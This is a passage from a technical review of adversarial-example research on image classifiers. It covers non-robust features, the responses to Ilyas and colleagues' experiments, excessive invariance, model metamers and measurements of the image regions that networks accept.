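The second experiment tested non-robust features directly. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, used PGD to find a small perturbation (ℓ2 norm at most 0.5) that made the network classify the image as that class, and labeled the perturbed image with that class. They then trained a new network only on these perturbed images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

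They chose the targets in two ways. In one data set the targets were random, so the visible object had almost no connection with the label. In the other, each class took the label of the next class on the list, so all the dogs were labeled "frog" and all the cats "deer". They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. As a control, they used a robust network to make the CIFAR-10 perturbations.

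| Training images | CIFAR-10 test, correct labels | CIFAR-10 test, shifted labels | Restricted ImageNet test, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | | 96.6% |
| Random targets, standard network | 63.3% | | 87.9% |
| Shifted targets, standard network | 43.7% | 16.2% | 64.4% |
| Random targets, robust network | 25.2% | | |
| Shifted targets, robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% | |

A person who learned from the images with shifted labels would call every dog a frog and get every test photograph wrong. The network trained on them gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of the photographs and the correct label for 43.7%. It must have learned mainly from the perturbations, since nothing else in the images matched the correct meaning of the labels. When the perturbations came from a robust network, the new network instead learned to give the visible objects their shifted labels.

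This experiment addresses whether the directions that fool a network also help predict the class of ordinary photographs, which the early theories left open. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the classifier used the sign of a + 10b, so a perturbation changes mostly b. Because b is unrelated to the class in ordinary images, a second classifier that learned to read the labels from b would do no better than chance on them. The networks in the experiment did much better than chance, so at least some of what PGD changed also predicts the class in untouched photographs.

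The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs that Recht and colleagues made for the same ten classes. The networks reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with shifted ones.

The experiment also suggests why perturbations transfer. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from the same kind of photographs, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool both. This would explain why perturbations transferred between Szegedy and colleagues' networks, which had no training images in common. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the shifted images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when trained normally. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result supports the explanation.

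### Visible features that leak into the labels

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, several of which reported new experiments. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the group that wrote the paper, answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the random targets don't fully remove the visible features. Suppose one robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. Among images that receive the label "cat" at random, half show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages zero. PGD then pushes each image towards "cat", which raises the average to 0.1. A new network could learn from this small difference to associate the feature with "cat", and would then classify ordinary photographs correctly using a feature that people can also see.

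Goh found that this leakage produces only a small amount of test accuracy. The 25.2% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured with random targets and a robust network probably comes from the same effect.

Leakage can't explain the result with shifted targets. In that dataset, all the images labelled "cat" show dogs, and the feature averages −0.9 after the perturbation. A network that uses this feature learns the wrong association and misclassifies the test images. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

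### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a perturbation can fool a network without carrying any useful pattern. He trained one target network and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. He then changed the aim of PGD from minimising L(f, x, t), the target network's loss for the wrong class t, to minimising

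L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where the fᵢ are the ten other networks and y is the correct class. The search therefore looks for changes that fool the target network and leave the other ten unaffected.

Nakkiran tested these perturbations on newly trained networks, and repeated the experiment with shifted targets.

| Perturbation and budget | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the images, correct labels | Same, shifted labels |
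|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but hardly ever transferred to other networks. A network trained on them learned to give the visible objects their shifted labels. The error here seems to be a peculiarity of one network's weights, much like the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed.

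The rows for ordinary PGD also qualify the original result, because in the ℓ∞ norm the new network classified images by their visible objects more often than by the perturbations. How much a network relies on non-robust features over visible ones evidently depends on the norm, the perturbation budget and the network.

In a second demonstration, Nakkiran built a task that he argued has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and random noise of up to 0.1, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve the task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 per pixel then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data,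 so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's later proof that a function that fits noisy labels must change steeply unless it has very many parameters.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both demonstrations. They replied that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features, only to show that such features exist and that removing the other causes would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also took the first demonstration as support for their account of transfer, because training on the perturbations that did not transfer between models did not teach a new model to classify ordinary images.

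Crawford and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026. Ordinary PGD perturbations led to 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. Nakkiran-style perturbations led to 11.3% and 7.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

### A flaw in the definition

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, tried to construct such features explicitly. He used weighted sums of pixels to tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. For a feature with weights a, the usefulness that remains under attack is

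average of y · f(x) − ε · ‖a‖ / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum and ‖a‖ is the length of the weights, if the budget is in the ℓ2 norm. A feature is fragile when its weights are large compared with the variation that they produce in real images.

Goh first looked at the natural components of the photographs, from coarse patterns to fine ones. The fine patterns were less robust and less useful than the coarse ones, and no single pattern was both non-robust and strongly useful. He then added all the non-robust patterns together, giving each the sign that matched the class. The sum was useful and non-robust, as in Tsipras and colleagues' model.

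He made a second useful, non-robust feature by mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. The score a + 10b from the tilted boundary is such a mixture. It meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature because an ℓ2 change of 0.2 takes its correlation with the class from 1 to about −1, even though the fragile part b contains no information about the class. Nakkiran objected on similar grounds that the definition is empty, since every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all real images.

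Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows such mixtures, but replied that mixtures can't explain the result of their experiment. If PGD had reversed only the useless part b, the useful part a would still have matched the original class, and a network trained on shifted targets would have learned the wrong answers. The evidence that predictive, fragile patterns exist is therefore stronger than Ilyas and colleagues' definition of them. Goh described finding a better definition as an open problem.

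### Copying another network's errors

Another comment, by Eric Wallace, treated the result as one example of learning from a network's errors. He showed that networks can also learn from mislabelled images without adversarial perturbations, and can even learn to read MNIST digits from mislabelled pictures of clothing. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this could work. A mediocre network may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A second network trained on such labels learns the same association, which often gives the right answer on ordinary photographs.

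On this reading, the labels in the MIT experiment are wrong only to people. They are the first network's answers to the perturbed images, and the second network learns to copy the first. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network must be copying features, not weights, because the experiment works across different architectures, and that this is their own explanation in different words.

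Nakkiran's perturbations are also evidence against a simple form of the copying explanation. The first network also gave the assigned answer for nearly all of those images, so a second network had just as many answers to copy. But the networks that Crawford and colleagues trained on such images with random targets scored only 11.3%. The first network's answers seem to help only when they depend on patterns that another network would also learn.

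Kumano and colleagues have since developed a mathematical theory of learning from perturbations. A linear classifier is enough to show how a perturbation can carry what a network has learned. Let w be the average training image, with the signs of the second class reversed, and let the classifier use w as its weights. The most effective ℓ2 perturbation towards a target t, which is either 1 or −1, adds ε · t · w/‖w‖ to the image. If a second classifier averages the perturbed images in the same way, using random targets as labels, its weights are

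average of t · (x + ε · t · w/‖w‖) = average of t · x + ε · w/‖w‖.

The signs are random, so the first part shrinks as the number of images grows, while the second part is the same for every image. For 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size whose values typically differ from the overall mean by 0.25, the first part has a length of about 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the second part at the usual limit on perturbation size. The second classifier therefore learns almost the same weights as the first classifier, even though its labels are random.

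This classifier would fail with shifted targets. If every label is reversed, the first part becomes −w, which is larger than the perturbation unless the budget exceeds half the distance between the class averages. To succeed, a classifier has to give more weight to a small, reliable difference than to a large, variable one, as the most accurate classifier in the earlier two-direction example does. With reversed labels and perturbations of length 0.2, its weights become about −4 and 250. The first weight is wrong, but the second outweighs it, so the classifier labels more than 99.9% of the original images correctly. Deep networks may learn from shifted targets for a similar reason, although they are much more complicated.

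*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the effect instead comes from how networks store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

### Training without labels

Li and colleagues asked whether the non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels. They used three methods, which train a network to give similar responses to altered versions of the same photograph, to fill in missing patches, or to remove random noise. They applied each method to images rebuilt from a robust or a standard network, as in the first MIT experiment. They then trained a linear classifier with labels on the resulting features and tested it on ordinary photographs.

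To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy after training on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.791 for every method when the training images were rebuilt from a robust network. When they were rebuilt from a standard network, the ratio fell to 0.433 with the first method and to 0.307 in the worst case. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and therefore not "real" features.

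Perturbations showed the same division. They transferred well between networks of different architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

The conclusion depends on the definition of a real feature. Li and colleagues require it to be useful under every method of training, but a pattern can predict the class very well without helping a network to fill in missing patches. The test images also put the unlabelled methods at a disadvantage. An image rebuilt from a standard network still shows the random object it started from, so a network that learns without labels will mostly learn about that object. The linear classifier then has to match these visible features to labels that have nothing to do with them. The low ratios show that non-robust features are hard to learn without labels,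 but they don't contradict the finding that these features predict the class.

### Sorting one kind of error from the other

After 2019, researchers had evidence for two kinds of adversarial example, those that reverse useful patterns and those that exploit a peculiarity of one network. Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different starting weights. They measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average answer, then divided that change by the typical difference in answers between ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation changes the other networks' answers as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it affects only the attacked network.

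The table gives the share of successful PGD perturbations that scored below 0.10 on CIFAR-10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | 3.5% |

Almost none of the successful perturbations of the standard network were specific to it at the usual limit of 8/255, but most were at 1/255. Weaknesses specific to one network therefore seem to require smaller changes to the images, while larger perturbations mostly reverse patterns that other networks also use.

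After small changes such as cropping, rotating or flipping, 95.1% of the adversarial images made with ordinary PGD kept the wrong label. Only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the correct class.

Isolated errors and shared patterns also responded differently to training. Crawford and colleagues used a method that favors weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 3/255, it reduced the share of isolated errors from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to reverse the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for a robust network. The non-robust features therefore remained as fragile as before, as Engstrom and colleagues had predicted in their replies.

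The score measures agreement between networks, which isn't quite the same as usefulness. Four networks with the same design could share a weakness that comes from the design and has no predictive value in photographs. Crawford and colleagues point out that their method assumes different training runs lead to similar boundaries. They also note that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds of error.

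*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the experiment with random targets to five sets of medical images. As its title indicates, the useful patterns also occur outside everyday photographs. But random targets allow some leakage of visible features, so this is the weaker version of the experiment.

None of these experiments measures how much a standard network relies on non-robust features when it classifies an ordinary photograph. The experiments with mislabelled images show that a network can use these features when the visible objects are no help or indicate the wrong class. In an ordinary photograph, the visible objects and the non-robust features usually indicate the same class. *Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for unperturbed images where they disagree. It identifies test images that robust networks classify better than standard ones, and attributes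 the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. If that is right, standard networks rely on these features in everyday use. The images alone would not be enough evidence for this, because any two networks with different training make some different errors.

### Properties of objects or artefacts

Even if non-robust features predict the class, it's unclear what they correspond to in the world. Buckner asked whether they are real properties of the objects or artefacts of how people record and process the images. A faint regularity in pictures of frogs might come from the texture of a frog's skin, which people could in principle learn to see, or from the cameras or image compression used for most of the frog pictures in the collection. Either would raise accuracy on test photographs from the same source, so the MIT experiments can't distinguish them. Unlike a property of the frog, an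 artefact should stop being useful when the cameras or the processing change.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found evidence that perturbations contain patterns people can recognise. They suspected that noise specific to each network hides these patterns. Averaging the perturbations from many networks should reduce the noise and preserve what the networks share. With 270 independent networks, the noise shrinks by a factor of √270, or about 16, so a shared pattern a tenth as strong as the noise would end up stronger than the noise.

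The researchers attacked 270 ImageNet networks on 200 photographs from 20 classes, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph, and averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations for each photograph. The averages often showed the outline of the object in the photograph, such as a shark or a tree frog, with light and dark reversed. People who saw only the amplified averages, without the photographs, picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% by guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations correctly classified 56.0% of the averages, but only 5.5% of the perturbations from a single network.

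The recognisable part also causes much of the drop in accuracy. The researchers gave every pixel of the averaged perturbation the same strength, 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested it on four networks. Average accuracy fell from 81.8% to 13.2%. When they kept only the part inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the type of attack. The part outside the outline lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

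These perturbations were designed to cause any wrong answer, and they seem to work by weakening the evidence for the correct class. The MIT experiments used perturbations designed to produce a particular wrong class, so the two results may concern partly different patterns. Menn and colleagues also report that shapes from another class tend to appear when the attack targets a particular class. At least some of what a perturbation changes therefore belongs to the object, and people don't notice it because it is faint and buried in noise. However, the averages contain only what 270 networks share, and the rest of each perturbation could still be artefacts or weaknesses specific to one network.

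## From 2019: Images that networks accept and people do not

The opposite of an adversarial example is an image changed so much that a person sees a different object, or none at all, while the network's answer stays the same. Every classifier needs some tolerance of change, called invariance, because a dog in dim light is still a dog. Invariance becomes excessive when it extends to changes that would make a person give a different answer.

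### The same logits for different pictures

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for pairs of images x and x* with

F(x*) = F(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x),

where F(x) is the list of logits and o(x) is the class that a person sees. An ordinary network discards information at every layer, which makes it hard to work out which images share the same logits. They therefore built a network that discards nothing. It turns the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph into 150,528 new values by steps that can all be reversed exactly. Of the new values, 1,000 are the logits, and the other 149,528 play no part in the classification. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary 18-layer ResNet.

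They then took the logits of one photograph, combined them with the unused values of another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all thousand classes. This worked for almost any pair of images. Gradient descent on the pixels produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, with closely matching logits.

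Many images must share the same logits, because 1,000 logits can't hold all the information in 150,528 input values. Surprisingly, these images include clear pictures of other classes. The information missing from the logits was also available to the network. On handwritten digits, a new classifier trained only on the values the original didn't use was more accurate than the original.

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to every MNIST training digit, in a position that gave away the class. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on them. When the researchers left the pixel out of the test images, the ResNet's error rate was 73.8%, compared with 90% for guessing, although people could still read the digits. The invertible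 network's error rate was 57.1%, which fell to 34.7% when the researchers added a penalty for any information about the class among the unused values.

Excessive invariance and ordinary adversarial vulnerability are different failures only when the size of the change to an image is limited. Without a limit, they describe the same errors from different starting points. Suppose an image looks like a dog but has the logits of a cat photograph. If the starting point is the cat photograph, the error is excessive invariance, because the network failed to respond to a change of class. If it is a photograph of a dog, the same error is adversarial vulnerability, because the network responded to a change that makes no difference to people.

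### How robustness can hide a change of class

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that making a network robust to small perturbations can make it ignore real changes of class, because norms match human judgement poorly. Suppose that the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has a length of 2, while thickening the strokes of the 3, which leaves it a 3, has a length of 3. A network that keeps the label 3 under every change up to length 2.5 must also call the 5 a 3. A network that keeps it only up to length 1.5 may still misread the thicker 3. No single limit prevents both errors. A measure of distance that always matched human judgement would, but finding one is as hard as classification itself, because a program could then label any image by finding the closest labelled example.

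They tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then moved the test digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of digits and the researcher on 88%. When the program could alter a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55%, altering about 26 pixels on average.

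Robust networks matched people's labels less often than a standard network did on the digits whose class had changed. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the standard network matched people's labels on 33% of these digits, and a network adversarially trained for that budget matched none. The sample was small because the program had succeeded on only 21 of 100 digits at this budget. But vulnerability to such changes rose steadily with the training budget, and even training with budgets below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable than a standard one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable in this way than standard ones.

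One network came with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network agreed with people on only about 60% of the 100 digits altered by the program and 12% of the 50 altered by hand. The proof is valid, but it assumes that no change within the 0.4 limit alters the true class.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute such a network's good score on ordinary test digits to overly robust features, which predict the class in a particular data set but have little to do with what defines the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Nearly all the pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one past 0.5, and the count stays much the same even when the digit turns into something else. MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, and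 the test set contains few of the in-between shapes on which such a rule would fail. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than a standard network.

The budget of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so these experiments don't show that today's robust networks overlook real changes of class in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that networks trained at 32/255 may overlook them, and cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. They also note that their results concern a network's final answer, not its internal responses. Engstrom and others had reported the reverse inside robust networks, where it is hard to find two images that people put in different classes but that have nearly the same logits.

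### Metamers: matching a network's internal response

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour because they have the same effect on the eye. Vision scientists call such lights metamers and use them to find out what information the eye discards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same internal response in a network as a natural image does.

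To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations at a chosen layer for a photograph. They then started from white noise and changed its pixels by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the activations at that layer matched. Each layer receives only the output of earlier ones, so a match at one layer produces a match at every later layer and the same final answer. They kept a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the photograph and its activations were far more similar to the photograph's than two random photographs' activations are to each other. Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt their training images in much the same way, but started from other photographs instead of noise.

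People then saw each metamer and chose one of 16 categories. If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should be able to recognise its metamers from every layer. They could recognise those from the first layers, largely because these still looked like the original photograph. Recognition then fell from layer to layer and was close to chance by the end, although the network classified the metamers as well as it did photographs. People's wrong answers had no detectable pattern, and many of the late metamers looked like noise. All ten networks in the main experiments showed this decline, including five trained on larger datasets.

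Neither labels nor a preference for texture is the cause. Networks that had learned without labels gave similar results, and networks trained on stylised images, which rely more on shape, had metamers that were just as unrecognisable. Leftover noise from the starting image does play a part. Adding a penalty for rough images to the search made the metamers of a standard AlexNet easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those of a robust AlexNet made without the penalty.

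Adversarial training made late metamers more recognisable in every network tested, though never as recognisable as photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. However, the evidence suggests that robustness itself does not make a network's invariances more like people's. Across 26 networks, robustness and the recognisability of the final metamers had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because robust networks as a group differed from the others. Among 25 networks that all had adversarial training, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

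Two modified versions of AlexNet support the same conclusion. One filters out fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, and the other begins with a block modelled on the primate visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but the first had much more recognisable metamers, mainly in the middle layers. Something about adversarial training besides the robustness it produces evidently helps make metamers recognisable.

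Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across all networks and layers, the metamers that people recognised were mostly those that other networks also recognised. The image changes that a network is insensitive to are therefore partly specific to that network, whereas adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to several convolutional networks at once can be recognisable even when matched at late layers. Matching several networks removes what is specific to each, much as averaging perturbations over 270 networks did for Menn and colleagues.

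People might have peculiar invariances too. Nobody can make metamers for a person's brain to check, because that would require reading all its responses and computing gradients through it. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced these invariances in networks, so a system doesn't need them to recognise objects.

### Large changes that leave the answer intact

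A metamer has to match thousands of activations. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, asked only that the network keep its answer while the image moves at least a certain distance from the original:

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y,

where f(x′) is the network's answer and y the correct class. The search is PGD with both parts reversed. Each step lowers the loss for the correct class, and the projection pushes the image outwards if it is too close to the original. Borji had proposed such images in 2022, and their unrecognisable content recalls the fooling images of 2014, but until the new study nobody had measured whether people really do worse on them than the network does.

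On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet still classified every image correctly, with close to 100% confidence, at ℓ2 distances of up to 16, which is 32 times the usual budget. Borji used a separately trained VGG-11 network as a stand-in for people, and also ran a pilot study with five people, who could answer "cannot tell". The table compares accuracy on these images with accuracy on images containing random noise of the same ℓ2 norm.

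| ℓ2 length of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, images from the search | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |
| VGG-11, images from the search | 93% | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | 48.5% |
| VGG-11, random noise | 93% | 54% | 20% | 15% | 14.5% |

The gap at the largest change is too wide to be an accident of the small sample, even though the 8% figure rests on 12 judgements and the true rate could plausibly be between 0% and 25%. The finer comparisons are much less certain. People's results on the images from the search and on the noisy images were not statistically distinguishable, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the search degrades a picture more than noise does.

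The models used as stand-ins for people also give inconsistent results. On CIFAR-10, both VGG-11 and CLIP recognised the images from the search better than noisy ones. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, at the largest change, CLIP recognised only 33% of the images from the search but 61% of the noisy ones. VGG-11 is a poor substitute for people because it recognised nearly half of the most altered images, while people recognised almost none.

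Borji found no link between this failure and ordinary robustness. An adversarially trained network with 45% accuracy under PGD kept its answer on all the altered images, just as the standard network did. Across the defended networks, the correlation between robust accuracy and resistance to large changes was about −0.02. This is weak evidence, because the search succeeded almost every time on every network, so resistance hardly varied. It is safer to conclude that adversarial training against perturbations of ordinary size doesn't prevent the failure.

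### How much of image space a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues asked how large the whole set of images is that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call it the network's perceptual manifold for that class:

{ x with every pixel value between 0 and 1 : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives class c. To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the log of this probability, keeping every value within the legal range. They stop once the probability exceeds 0.9. For most CIFAR-10 networks, they repeated this a million times per class.

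They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio compares how much the samples vary in different directions. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction, the ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other have a participation ratio of 10. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

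The other measure uses the distances from each sample to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. In d dimensions, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds t is t⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.0014 in five hundred, so d can be estimated from the ratios. In high dimensions the method needs an enormous number of samples. With fewer, it underestimates d, so the large values are only lower bounds.

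| Images | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | |
| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | |
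| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It converts an image and a caption into two vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how closely they point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as accepted if its similarity to the caption was at least 0.6. Photographs usually reach about 0.3 with a simple caption, and noise about 0.25. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise. A caption of random letters gave the same dimension, within measurement uncertainty.

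Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks and people are "exponentially" misaligned. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network would accept as cats exponentially many images that no person would. They propose that this is the origin of adversarial examples, because if the region for "cat" nearly fills the space of images, every photograph of a dog lies close to it. In this account, vulnerability depends on the dimension of the region a network accepts, which training can change, whereas in the concentration theorems it depends on the number of dimensions of the data, which is fixed.

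A toy model shows how dimension could determine distance. Suppose the accepted region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in squared distance on average. In each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, a random image is therefore off by 1/6, and the average squared distance is

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

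where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The second term is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough. For CIFAR-10, the first term is 510 when d is 10, and 2 when d is 3,060. With the widths that Salvatore and colleagues chose for their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

If the idea is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions, and those regions should lie further from a random image. Both predictions held in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, and its samples still looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and some samples for these classes were recognisable as the animals. The squared distance from noise to the region was close to zero for the standard network and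 about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions. The distance from photographs was only slightly smaller than from noise.

### Does dimension explain vulnerability?

The objections in this part are inferred from the study's definitions and numbers, unless a source is named. No experiment in this report has confirmed them.

The samples begin as noise, which already has almost the full number of dimensions. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the standard network's 3,060. The search moved these images only a very short distance, so they kept the spread they started with. Salvatore and colleagues also report that the standard network's samples have equal power at all frequencies, as white noise does. The value of 3,060 therefore mainly reflects the fact that a tiny change to almost any noise image is enough to make the network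 confident. It doesn't measure the shape of the whole region, which also contains most of the photographs that the network classifies correctly. A sample of those photographs would have a participation ratio of about 10.

Strictly speaking, each of these regions has 3,072 dimensions. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if an image has a probability above 0.9, a small enough change in any direction keeps it above 0.9. This is also true of robust networks, and people similarly tolerate small changes to a photograph in any direction. The measured dimensions describe how a particular sample spreads out, and the sample depends on how the researchers collected it.

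The sample for people consisted of photographs, but people can recognise a cat in many other kinds of image. They recognise line drawings and silhouettes, which Feather and colleagues mention as images on which networks do worse than people. They also recognise noisy images, and in Borji's pilot they named 81% of photographs correctly after noise with a length of 2.5 was added. If pixel values in photographs typically vary by 0.25, this noise adds only about 3% to the total variance and would raise the participation ratio from 10 to about 11. Drawings, paintings and unusual views might raise it further, but nobody knows by how much. People do reject images that look like pure noise, so the mismatch is real, but the ratio of 3,060 to 10 does not measure its size.

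The threshold of 0.6 also weakens the comparison for CLIP. It is twice what photographs usually reach, so the accepted set leaves out ordinary photographs of bedrooms. The experiment shows that a search can turn noise into an extremely strong match for any caption, meaningful or not. It is weaker evidence about which images CLIP would classify as bedrooms in normal use, where only the best match among several captions counts.

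The toy model also fits standard networks better than robust ones. The longest change within the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 has a squared length of about 3. The first term of the formula puts only regions with at least 3,054 dimensions that close to a random image. A region with 250 dimensions is at a squared distance of 470, only slightly less than the 510 for ten dimensions, so a network with 250-dimensional regions should be almost perfectly robust. The best networks in the study still fail on more than a quarter of test images. One reason for the mismatch is that an adversarial example only has to give a wrong class the highest logit, not a probability of 0.9. Robust networks usually give the correct class of a test photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%, so many photographs lie outside the region for their own class, and many adversarial examples probably lie outside every region.

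The noise objection doesn't explain the trend across networks, because every search began from the same kind of noise. For robust networks, the samples ended up further away and varied in fewer directions. But a correlation across finished networks can't show that the lower dimension made them robust. Adversarial training penalises a network whenever a small change alters its answer, so a search that starts from noise has to make larger changes before the network becomes confident. If these changes follow similar patterns each time, the samples will vary in fewer directions. Robustness would then cause the lower dimension, or the training would cause both.

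Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on non-robust features can't explain why the entire region contracts. But it might, because a network that no longer responds to thousands of faint patterns would also require larger and more structured changes to the noise. Feather and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the correlation they found between robustness and recognisable metamers largely disappeared among networks with the same kind of training.

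None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of these regions. A direct test would be to train networks to assign lower confidence to noise-like images, without showing them adversarial versions of photographs, and measure whether robust accuracy rises as the dimension falls.

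## From 2019: What robust training and larger data sets change

Researchers developed adversarial training to make networks harder to fool, but it also works as an experiment on what networks learn. If a standard network and a robust one have the same design and learn from the same photographs and labels, any differences in their internal features should come from the adversarial training. From 2019, several groups made this comparison, and researchers later examined how much more robust networks could become when they were larger and trained on more data.

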